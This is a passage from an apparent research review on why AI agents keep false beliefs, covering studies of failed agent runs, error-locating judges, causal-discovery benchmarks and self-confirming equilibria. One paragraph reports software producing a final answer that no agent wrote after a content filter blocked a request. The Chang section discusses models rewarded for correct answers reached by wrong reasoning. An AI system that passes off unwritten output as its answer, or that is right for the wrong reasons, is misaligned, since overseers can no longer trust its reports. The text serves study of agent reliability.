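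Noticing a problem didn't solve it either. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool reported that something was wrong. The agents responded in 34 runs, usually by trying again or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the false belief or other wrong state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents soon got stuck in a slightly different way.

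The study includes only failed runs. If an agent noticed contradicting evidence and corrected itself, it probably succeeded, so its run would not be in the sample. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that agents ignore contradicting evidence 88% of the time, or that their corrections never work. In several of the 95 runs, the agent repaired an earlier mistake and then failed because of a different one.

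Some agents also had less chance to recover. In about 16 of the runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

The labels are also uncertain, since no person has checked a sample of Claude's records. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs. Where Claude chose an earlier step than they did, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the false assumption behind the later step. The two collections date from 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

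### Which controls would have reached the mistakes

For each run, Claude also judged which safeguards could have detected the mistake and reached the part of the system that it affected. Several could apply to the same run:

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the goal, limits and conditions for success | 67% |
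| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that have stalled | 40% |
| A record of the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Most often, the most direct remedy was to record sources, mainly because this would block fabrications. An agent that has to link every search result it stores to the original search can't easily store one it invented.

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. In the remaining four, the mistake had already spread to information that several agents shared.

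Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with any of these safeguards, so the percentages show where a safeguard could have acted, not how often it would have worked. A separate judge, for example, might read the crucial evidence and overlook it, just as the agent did.

They use a simple calculation with invented numbers to show why correction matters. Suppose a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up a serious mistake at each step, and a run with such a mistake has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step. If nobody corrects mistakes, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If there is also a 25% chance of correcting the mistake at each step, about six in ten survive. The agent makes new mistakes at the same rate in both cases.

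### Locating a hidden mistake

Correcting a false belief requires finding it first. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied this with 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. Unlike the 95 failed runs, this collection includes successful ones, so it can show how often agents recover.

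After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, language models that read the agent's reasoning judged that the agent never noticed the mistake. Agents that did notice usually did so because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues treat these figures as rough indications because they come from smaller samples than the study's other results.

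Agents' success depended heavily on their environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test often exposed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents using a computer terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. They got less useful feedback, so they often knew something was wrong but did not find a repair that worked.

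Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference probably comes from difficult situations that last several steps, which the comparison doesn't separate from the effect of the earlier mistake.

A reviewer who looks only at the end of a run will miss most of these problems. In 84.1% of failed runs in these two areas, the final step looked correct on its own. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up through several weak decisions rather than a single decisive mistake.

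Models often fail to find an error even when they read the whole run. Rahman and colleagues asked six language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. The best models came within three steps of the mistake about half the time, which could help a person find it. But an automatic repair that goes back to the wrong step may keep the false belief or discard good work.

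The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but they made very different errors. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were actually correct. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%, and about a third of the runs it flagged were correct. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that a separate judge would score well below the 74% figure in practice.

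Training a model specifically for this job seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with a label for every step, and report that it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. They then used Scout to choose the most promising of several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, from 81.8% for a single attempt by the best agents. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%.

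The gain was much smaller on software tasks, where Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. Choosing among finished attempts also works only if at least one of them is right, and it does not change what the agents in the other attempts believe. Rahman and colleagues suggest using Scout to interrupt an agent at its first mistake, but they have not tested this.

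## Wrong causal beliefs from badly designed experiments

An agent can notice every result, update its beliefs correctly and still reach a false causal conclusion. This happens when its experiment would have produced the same result whether its hypothesis was true or false.

Suppose the truth about the office network is this chain:

router load → router temperature → dropped connections

The agent suspects that load causes dropped connections. It tosses a coin every hour and, on heads, sends extra traffic through the router. In those hours the router runs 4 degrees hotter, and each degree adds half a dropped connection per hour, so the agent counts two more dropped connections than usual. The count is right, and the coin toss rules out a common cause. But the agent then reports that load causes dropped connections directly, when it does so only by heating the router.

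The experiment measured the total effect of load, which includes every route from load to dropped connections. If effects are proportional to their causes, you can calculate the total effect by multiplying the strengths along each route and adding the results. There is only one route here, so the total effect is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The direct effect, which is the effect of load when all the other variables are held fixed, is zero.

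| Experiment | If load acts directly | If load acts only through temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Raise load and let temperature vary | More dropped connections | More dropped connections |
| Raise load and hold temperature fixed | More dropped connections | No change |

The first experiment can't separate the two hypotheses, however long it runs. In the second, the agent uses a fan to keep the router at 40 degrees while varying the load. The number of dropped connections stays the same, which shows that load doesn't cause the drops directly. An agent that believed it did would expect a cooling fan to be useless and might recommend a bigger router.

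The first experiment can also hide a real cause. If load also directly prevented two dropped connections per hour, the two routes would cancel out and the agent would see no effect.

Setting the router's temperature is a more reliable way to hold it fixed than picking out hours when it happened to be the same. Suppose a hidden power fault sometimes heats the router and also cuts connections. Among hours at 45 degrees, those with low load are more likely to have had the fault, since something other than load must have heated the router. High load would then seem to prevent dropped connections.

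Asking an expert can lead to the same mistake. If the agent asks whether load causes dropped connections, a technician can truthfully say yes even if the effect is indirect. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a simulated expert that says yes whenever any causal chain leads from one variable to the other, so a correct answer can leave a false arrow in the graph. An expert who knew which effects were direct produced fewer false arrows and found just as many true ones.

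### The blicket test

Psychologists use a puzzle called the blicket test to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Blickets look like other objects, so the learner has to try combinations. The machine follows either an "any" rule, where one blicket is enough to turn on the light, or an "all" rule, where every blicket has to be on the machine. The learner knows neither the rule nor which objects are blickets, so there are 32 hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight.

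*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the test into a text game with two blickets. At each step, a model added or removed one object and learned whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, it had to say which objects were blickets. Models from several families did systematically worse under the "all" rule, especially with eight objects.

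The "all" rule isn't harder in itself. A program that always chose the step with the highest expected information gain solved every puzzle. With eight objects, it took 12.7 steps on average under "all" and 14.6 under "any".

The models chose less informative tests. At the end of the eight-object games, GPT-4o's observations fitted about 39 false hypotheses on average under the "all" rule, but fewer than one under "any". Random moves left about 63 under "all" and 29 under "any". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did no better than random moves under "all". Yet it answered almost perfectly when GX-Chen and colleagues gave it the ideal program's observations, so its mistakes came mainly from its choice of tests.

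In one game DeepSeek-R1 played, objects 5 and 7 were the blickets, under the "all" rule. By its own account, the model added objects until the light came on with object 7, then removed object 7 and put it back. The light went off and on again, and the model concluded that object 7 was the only blicket. But the other seven objects were on the machine every time the light was on, so the observations it described fit 128 explanations: object 7 alone, or object 7 with any combination of the others. Removing object 5 would have turned off the light and exposed the mistake.

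GPT-4o did worse under "all" even with the ideal observations, so poor tests weren't the only problem. In one game, it wrongly recalled that a single object had lit the machine. More reasoning didn't help the models choose tests, and o3-mini and o4-mini ruled out hypotheses more slowly under "all" when they reasoned for longer.

Most of the models showed a bias towards "any" similar to one that psychologists had already found in adults. In an earlier study, four-year-olds who saw evidence for an "all" machine applied that rule to new objects, while adults tended to default to "any". GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models learn this bias from text written by adults, but they didn't test this explanation.

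### Listing hypotheses and trying to eliminate them

GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by making the model consider many hypotheses at once. The model writes each hypothesis as a short program that predicts whether the light will be on. Ordinary code runs these programs against every observation so far and discards any that made a wrong prediction. The model then receives the remaining hypotheses and has to choose an action that could disprove some of them. If none remain, it writes more.

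With enough hypotheses on the initial list, the model chose better tests and answered as accurately under "all" as under "any". Some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, which told the model to consider only rules where any one blicket turns on the light or all of them are needed. In the original game, the models were told only that there was a hidden rule. The method also rules out a hypothesis after a single contradictory result, which is safe here because the machine never gives a false reading.

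A simpler remedy is to ask for tests that differ from earlier ones. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples, and are told whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12. But if the true rule is "any increasing numbers", every triple that fits the player's guess also fits the true rule, so such tests can't show that the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show it, because that triple fits only the true rule.

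All eleven model versions that Jhaveri and colleagues tested proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Telling the models to take one property of the last triple and try its opposite raised the average success rate of the six that reason before answering from 42% to 55%. The same instruction helped reasoning models in a blicket test with an extra rule, raising Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%. However, it lowered the success rate of two of the four models that answered without reasoning.

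A test is useful when the leading hypotheses predict different results. This can be true even of a test that fits the player's guess. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, the answer can be "no", which disproves the guess.

### How adults and newer models compare

Earlier studies had mostly shown adults a fixed series of results. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults chose their own tests on a machine with four objects, and so did six language models. Success meant identifying both the rule and the exact set of objects that worked the machine:

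| Learner | Success under "all" | Success under "any" |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, so the bias isn't inevitable in language models. But every model still did worse under "all", and the table shows that a test with only the familiar rule would be misleading, because DeepSeek-reasoner would look perfect. Samiei and colleagues also compare the models with "top" humans, but they define this group as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten it. The samples are also fairly small, with 24 games per model and 51 adults for each rule.

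Two other groups of adults show that people can fail to find the right cause even when they see good evidence. Each person in one group watched all the tests and results of someone who had chosen their own tests. Under the "all" rule, these observers identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the people they watched, who saw the same evidence. People in the other group proposed their own tests but received results from somebody else's, and only 12% identified the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that choosing tests helps mainly when learners see the results of the tests they chose.

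### When every experiment costs money

A learner can solve a four-object blicket puzzle by trying all 16 combinations. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a limited budget for gathering evidence. Each problem has one outcome and a set of variables with meaningless names, and the agent has to find which variables directly affect the outcome and by how much.

The agent can buy observations or, at a higher price, experiments. For each experiment, it chooses which variables to set and two sets of values to compare. The program then randomly divides the sample between the two sets. A controlled experiment changes one variable and holds all the others fixed, which rules out indirect routes like the one through router temperature. The study covers 6,727 runs with 13 models, including 3,802 on linear problems, where effects are proportional to their causes.

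To separate designing experiments from interpreting results, Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data on 15 problems. With data from controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14. With the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free, it did so in nine. The data from these experiments was accurate but measured total effects. The model could have obtained better data in either case. With only 15 problems, the difference could be partly due to chance.

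In another test, Liu and colleagues showed the model the correct causal graph and asked only for the size of each direct effect. The model ran no controlled experiments in any of the 15 runs.

### Where the errors came from

A program traced each wrong conclusion in the full set of runs to the first step where the agent failed. It attributed 94.4% of errors on linear problems, and 84.5% on problems with curved relationships, to how the agent designed its experiments rather than how it read the results.

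The 94.4% figure depends heavily on what counts as evidence. The program looked only at experiments and ignored the observations that agents had bought. Those observations were often enough to find the answer with a regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the effect of each variable while accounting for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 3,643 errors, crediting the agent with evidence whenever a regression on its observations would have given the right answer:

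| First step at which the agent failed | Experiments only | Experiments and observations |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested the variable | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Got no evidence that isolated the direct effect | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Used too small a sample | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Had the evidence but didn't draw the right answer from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Submitted an answer while the evidence was unclear | 3.6% | 3.6% |

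The first three rows count as design errors, and their share falls from 94.0% to 31.3% if agents get credit for regressions they never ran. Liu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on how much observations could change the result. Even so, the drop means that many agents already had the data they needed and didn't analyse it. Most of the errors came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but design errors made up at least 85% of errors in each of the three other models with enough errors to compare.

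The problems were solvable. On five of them, a short program that ran regressions on observations found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six language models succeeded in a total of 16 of 48 runs on the same five problems, though they had at least five times the program's budget. The regression worked so well partly because these problems have no hidden variables.

### More money mostly buys coverage

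Giving an agent 125 times the budget raised its success rate on linear problems from 17% to 78%. But it ran controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and even then in only 15% of runs. It mostly used the extra budget to test more variables. The share of its errors that came from never testing a variable fell from 90% to zero, while the share from testing without proper control rose from 6% to 81%. The 81% figure is imprecise because only 16 errors remained at the largest budget.

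Uncontrolled tests can raise the success rate because they are misleading only in some graphs. If no variable lies between a cause and the outcome, the total effect equals the direct effect. Uncontrolled tests accounted for 1% of errors in graphs of this kind and 44% in graphs with intermediate variables. An agent that relies on uncontrolled tests can therefore look competent until it works on a graph with intermediate variables.

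On problems with curved relationships, a larger budget also led to better experiments. The median number of controlled experiments per run rose from 4 to 14.

### Getting agents to run controlled experiments

Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised the success rate from 21% to 64%, and the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was seven cases per purchase, close to the 6.6 that a controlled test needed on those problems. Controlled tests need fewer cases because the other variables can't add variation to the outcome. Liu and colleagues think the limit worked because it imposed a sample size that the agent wouldn't have chosen itself.

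Written instructions helped too. Three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per problem when given a five-step procedure, and their success rates reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without instructions, reached 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a procedure can teach the behaviour but not the ability behind it. Their figures only partly support this, because two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted reached 60% and 53%, lower than the rates of two of the three models that followed the procedure.

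Some agents already use controls in more realistic research. *EurekaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover new scientific insights, lists holding a competing factor fixed as a common good habit of AI scientist agents. This fits Liu and colleagues' study, in which six models attempted the same 15 problems. Two of the models ran about ten controlled experiments per problem, and the other four ran at most one.

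You can't tell from correct answers alone whether an agent has this habit. The two weakest of those six models gathered conclusive evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of runs. Someone who relies on an agent's causal claims should also check which experiments it ran.

### Drawing too many arrows

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) asked agents to find the whole causal graph of four to seven variables. The agents received 15 to 50 observations and could run a few experiments, each of which set a single variable. They couldn't hold an intermediate variable fixed while changing another, so they had to separate direct from indirect effects by analysing the data.

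Deb and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with PC, a standard algorithm that tests which variables are independent and then applies rules to work out the direction of the connections between them. When PC left connections undirected, a simple extra step set the value of the variable with the most undirected connections and checked which of its neighbours changed.

| Method | Share of its arrows that were right | Share of true arrows it found | F1 |
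|---|---|---|---|
| PC with experiments | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Random graphs | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% |

PC drew an arrow only when it had fairly strong evidence and left other connections undirected. The language models drew more arrows, and most of them were wrong. If an agent uses its arrows to infer others, one false arrow can reverse several more.

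Experiments didn't reliably help the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% when it could only observe and 31.7% when it could also run experiments. When the models could experiment, statistical tools didn't improve their scores either, because the models spent more time on calculations, ran fewer experiments and drew fewer arrows. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, basic statistical tools helped more than multiplying the budget by 125. One likely reason is that their agents could collect plenty of observations, which were often enough to identify the direct causes.

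Deb and colleagues present their results as a check of the benchmark, not a verdict on language models. The graphs contain so many arrows that random guessing scores 23.6%, slightly above GPT-5.4's score. The researchers tested two models with one prompt design each, on eight problems at each of six difficulty levels. PC also had an advantage because the problems satisfy its assumptions, with no hidden causes and only linear effects. At the two levels with the least data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than PC.

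### Keeping the beliefs outside the model

If a language model jumps to conclusions about whole graphs, a separate program could hold the beliefs and ask the model only narrow questions. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, propose a method of this kind called A-CBO. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of which variables are correlated and proposes eight candidate graphs. The program gives them equal probabilities.
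2. The program works out what each graph predicts for questions such as "Does D change if we set A?", and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
3. The model answers that question three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
4. The program makes a soft update that assumes a 10% error rate. A graph that predicted the answer gains a factor of nine over one that didn't.
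5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until one graph is almost certain, or for at most 20 rounds.

On Corr2Cause, a test of whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, A-CBO raised the F1 score of the model GLM-5.1 from 34.2 to 93.2 without any training. A smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically for the test scored 92.0. Roy and Parbhoo also report 83.2% accuracy on a harder version with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in that version was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

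Despite its name, the method runs no experiments. The model only predicts what an intervention would do, using the same description it started with. This is a serious limitation because different graphs can imply exactly the same correlations. Roy and Parbhoo's main example compares the chain A → B → C with a graph in which B causes both A and C. In both graphs, all three variables are correlated, and A and C become independent once B is known. Setting A would change C only in the chain. The model has to guess which graph is true, because the description fits both and only a real intervention could distinguish them.

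### When the narrow answers are wrong

A-CBO can recover from occasional independent errors, because later correct answers can cancel a wrong one. This takes extra questions, and Roy and Parbhoo's guarantee doesn't allow for enough of them. With *n* candidate graphs and an error rate η, they claim that the method finds the true graph within

log *n* ÷ log((1 − η)/η)

rounds, rounded up, with a probability of at least 1 − *n*η^*T*, where *T* is that number of rounds. For 100 graphs and a 10% error rate, this gives three rounds and a 90% chance of success. But three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible patterns, so they can't reliably identify one graph among 100 even if every answer is true. That would take at least seven questions, and the theory of noisy questions puts the number at about 13 when a tenth of the answers are wrong. The proof goes wrong by assuming that every answer is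 correct and counts against every false graph. In the experiments, most models needed eight to 12 rounds to choose among only eight graphs.

Persistent errors are more dangerous because taking three votes doesn't expose them, and asking a different question may not either. For example, if a model has wrongly learned that A causes B, its answers about whatever B affects will probably be wrong too. After a few such answers, the program would assign almost all the probability to a false graph, even though it had applied Bayes' rule correctly. The program also can't find the true graph if the model left it off the original list.

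Roy and Parbhoo assume that the model's answers are right more than half the time. If the answers are usually wrong, asking more questions increases the program's confidence in the wrong graph. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that answer quality limits the method, and that weaker models come close to random guessing on large graphs.

It is safer to let the model suggest where to look but base beliefs on real data. Hiremath and colleagues did this by letting an expert choose the order of tests but not their results. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) does the same when searching for equations that fit data. The language model suggests which variables and mathematical operations to try, while a separate program builds the equations and keeps those that score best on fixed numerical criteria. This gave the best overall balance of accuracy, simplicity,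 stability and cost among the methods tested, and used less than a twentieth as many tokens as methods in which the model did everything. A bad suggestion can still waste time or leave out the right equation, but the model can't make a poor equation fit the data.

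## False causal beliefs that the agent's own choices confirm

Suppose an agent managing an office network believes the router will fail unless it is restarted every morning. The agent restarts it each day, and the router works. The agent reads this result correctly and applies Bayes' rule, but it learns nothing about whether the restarts are needed, because the router would have worked anyway. Only skipping a restart could expose the mistake, and the agent avoids doing so because it expects the router to fail.

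This agent has a self-confirming belief, like the diner who never goes back to a restaurant, because its own choices keep it from seeing the evidence against that belief. It may update perfectly on what it does see and still stay wrong, whereas an agent in a belief trap gets useful answers but updates badly on them.

### Giving up on a good option too early

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The familiar one always pays 0.5 points. The new one pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so it is better by 0.1 points on average. The agent doesn't know this probability and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* payouts in *n* trials, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

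(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The estimate starts at 0.5. The agent uses the new option until failures outnumber payouts, which brings the estimate below 0.5. It then returns to the familiar option permanently.

The first trial fails 40% of the time, so 40% of agents give up after one trial. Requiring three trials before the agent decides only lowers this share to 35.2%. An agent that gets past this point can still give up later after a run of bad luck. With no required trials, the chance that failures ever outnumber payouts is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds.

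| Compulsory trials | Gives up as soon as it can | Ever gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% |
| 50 | 6% | 12% |

An agent that overrates an option usually corrects the mistake, because it keeps using the option and seeing it fail. If the new option succeeded only 40% of the time, an agent that overrated it would be certain to abandon it eventually, after five trials on average.

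Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. An option with variable results is more likely to disappoint early on, so learners tend to drop it even if it is better on average. Denrell and March offered this as another explanation for why people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which others had attributed to character or culture.

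Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even when learners choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it completely. Most learners who follow Bayes' rule also end up underestimating an option's value.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists describe the same problem among several players. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a weaker equilibrium, in which each player chooses a best response to their own beliefs about the others. These beliefs have to be correct only about situations that arise when everyone plays this way.

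For example, a shop owner may believe that raising prices would make a rival start a price war, and so never raise them. The rival would have raised its prices too. The owner correctly predicts everything the rival does, but is wrong about how the rival would react to a price increase.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls false beliefs about untried actions "superstitions" and applies the idea to economic policy. A government can have an accurate record of how the economy behaves under its current policy and still be wrong about what another policy would do.

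### When the agent never considers the truth

The shop owner could learn the truth by raising prices once. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) studies agents who cannot learn the truth from any amount of data, because their list of possible explanations leaves it out. The question is then which false explanation they will settle on.

Under Bayes' rule, it settles on the explanation that fits its data best. Esponda and Pouzo measure how badly an explanation fits by

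misfit = average of log(true probability of a result ÷ probability the explanation gives it)

The average weights each situation the agent meets and each action it takes by how often it occurs. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent takes the best actions given its beliefs, and its beliefs best fit the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. If the agent's list includes the truth, the equilibrium is also self-confirming.

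One example is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the instructor's comments have no effect. Students who did badly the first time will usually do better the second time, because a very bad performance is unlikely to be repeated. This is called regression to the mean, and the instructor's model leaves it out. She assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus the effect of her comment, plus chance.

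If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the explanation that best fits her data is that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by the same amount. She then starts criticising some good performances too, which changes the data she sees. Suppose she dislikes being unfair, so that criticising a good performance lowers her utility by twice the amount by which it beat the average. In equilibrium, she criticises 81% of performances and believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43.

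The instructor uses both praise and criticism all the time, but she is misled because her choice between them depends on the student's first performance, which also explains the improvement. If she chose by coin toss, the praised and criticised students would do equally well on average in both performances, and she would correctly find that her comments have no effect. Her model would still leave out regression to the mean, but it would no longer mislead her about her comments.

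### Steady states and impossible observations

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents that are uncertain which causal model is true. On each turn, the agent sets some variables, observes others and updates its beliefs. It reaches a steady state when its action is best given its beliefs and the result leaves those beliefs unchanged.

In their example of a wrong steady state, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects. Agents in this framework plan ahead and consider the value of information, but the tribe is certain of its causal model, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping the ritual.

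Another example is a story about colonial India, where a governor pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the snakes to disappear, but people start breeding them for the money. Some of the snakes escape, and soon there are more than before. The governor had considered only one causal model, in which this result was impossible. He can't use Bayes' rule to update his beliefs, because he would have to divide by a probability of zero.

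Halpern and colleagues solve this by giving the agent backup beliefs, which it switches to when an observation rules out everything it believed. For every set of models that an observation might leave possible, the framework specifies in advance how likely the agent would then consider each model. The agent doesn't need to be aware of these beliefs beforehand.

In the example, the governor ends the bounty because his backup belief is assumed to be the true model. If his backup belief had been that the weather was to blame, he might have kept paying.

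The governor discovers his mistake because his false model leads him to take an action and wrongly predicts the result. The tribe's false model leads it to perform the ritual, but the true model also predicts that the sun will rise afterward, so the sunrise doesn't expose the mistake. Whether a false belief survives therefore depends on which action it leads the agent to take, as well as on how wrong it is.

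If chance plays no part and the agent's list of candidate models includes the true one, the agent always reaches a steady state, though possibly a wrong one. If chance does play a part and the true model is missing from the list, the agent's behaviour may never settle. Suppose an agent is certain that one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay out 50% of the time. While the agent pulls the left lever, the results make it increasingly confident that the right one is better, so it eventually switches. The same then happens with the right lever, and the agent keeps switching forever. It never questions its assumption about the levers, because no single result can rule out both possibilities.

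### Learning traps in people

In psychology, a learning trap is a false belief that persists despite long experience. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) tested for one with 101 people who played beekeepers online. On each of 64 turns, a player saw a cartoon bee and chose whether to harvest honey from its hive or avoid it. Harvesting earned the player 2 cents if the bee was friendly and cost 10 cents if it was dangerous.

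The bees varied in four features, such as stripes and the number of legs. A quarter of the varieties were dangerous, all sharing a particular combination of two features. Suppose striped bees with six legs are the dangerous ones. A player who gets stung by a few of them may blame the stripes and avoid all striped bees. The player then avoids every further sting but misses a third of the friendly hives, and never finds out that striped bees with two legs are friendly.

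One group learned whether a bee was dangerous only when they harvested, while the other learned this every time. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also matched a one-feature rule more closely, so their lower accuracy wasn't simply due to more random choices. The groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people in the second group harvested from nearly every hive.

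The first group also had less information, which could explain its lower accuracy. Rich and Gureckis used a simulation to separate the effect of how much feedback a learner gets from the effect of which bees the feedback is about. A simulated learner that received feedback only on the bees it chose to harvest from kept avoiding some friendly ones, but this bias disappeared when it received feedback on the same number of turns, selected at random.

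*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes a later version of the game in which the effect was also strong. Fewer than 25% of people learned the two-feature rule when feedback depended on their choices, but most did when they always received feedback. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 215 adults. In the frequent-gains version, 39% of those whose feedback depended on their choices were using a one-feature rule after 128 learning turns.

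Li and colleagues also tried a version with the payoffs reversed, so that players lost 1 point from most bees and gained 3 from a quarter of them. When feedback depended on players' choices, the odds of using the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than in the original version. They suggest that frequent losses make people more attentive. The asymmetry behind the hot stove effect may also explain the result. In the reversed game, a player who follows a one-feature rule harvests from as many dangerous varieties as friendly ones, and so keeps seeing evidence that the rule is wrong.

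### Do rewards for correct answers entrench wrong causal models?

An agent's training may also reinforce a false causal belief. Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, argues that this happens when developers reward language models only for correct outcomes. In one of Chang's examples, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time because those shelves are near a busy loading dock. A model that attributes the falls to colour will often predict correctly and earn the same reward as one that attributes them to the dock. Chang argues that repeated rewards strengthen the model's false belief. The mistake shows only when someone puts a red shelf far from the dock, where packages fall 10% of the time.

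A reward that depends only on the answer can't distinguish these two models. In Liu and colleagues' study, agents in some runs named the right causes with little conclusive evidence, and this reward would have counted those runs as successes. Only a training experiment could test the separate claim that repeated rewards make the wrong explanation harder to change.

Chang proposes adding a penalty for wrong causal predictions:

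total loss = task loss + *λ* × (gap between predicted and observed effects of interventions) + *μ* × (inconsistency in the causal graph)

The numbers *λ* and *μ* set the weight of each penalty. Chang offers a proof that an agent trained this way can't settle on a wrong causal model, because the penalty stays above zero as long as the model is wrong. But the penalty stays above zero only if the agent carries out interventions whose results its model predicts wrongly. The agent that restarts the router correctly predicts that the router will then work, so the gap and the penalty are both zero.

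A second proof shows that the agent eventually learns the true effects of its actions, provided it tries every possible setting infinitely often. Chang assumes the agent's exploration policy will ensure this. The penalty alone gives the agent no reason to skip a restart, and could even encourage it to avoid tests its model might fail.

Chang evaluated six existing models and didn't train any, so the experiments don't test the penalty or the claim about entrenchment. The models judged 1,360 causal claims. All the claims are labeled unjustified in the benchmark, so a model that rejected every one would have scored perfectly. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted 17.3% of them and GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7%.

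Chang then tried to correct the wrong answers. Asking "Are you sure?" corrected 24.5% of GPT-5.2's mistakes, while a specific critique corrected 77.6%. But the critique told the model that its answer was wrong and gave it the benchmark's own explanation, so the result shows that the model can often accept a correction, not that it could find one itself. GPT-5.2 made only about 50 mistakes, and some may not have been mistakes. Of the six claims that every model accepted, Chang marks three for review because the benchmark's answer may be wrong.

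### Exploring after the agent has made up its mind

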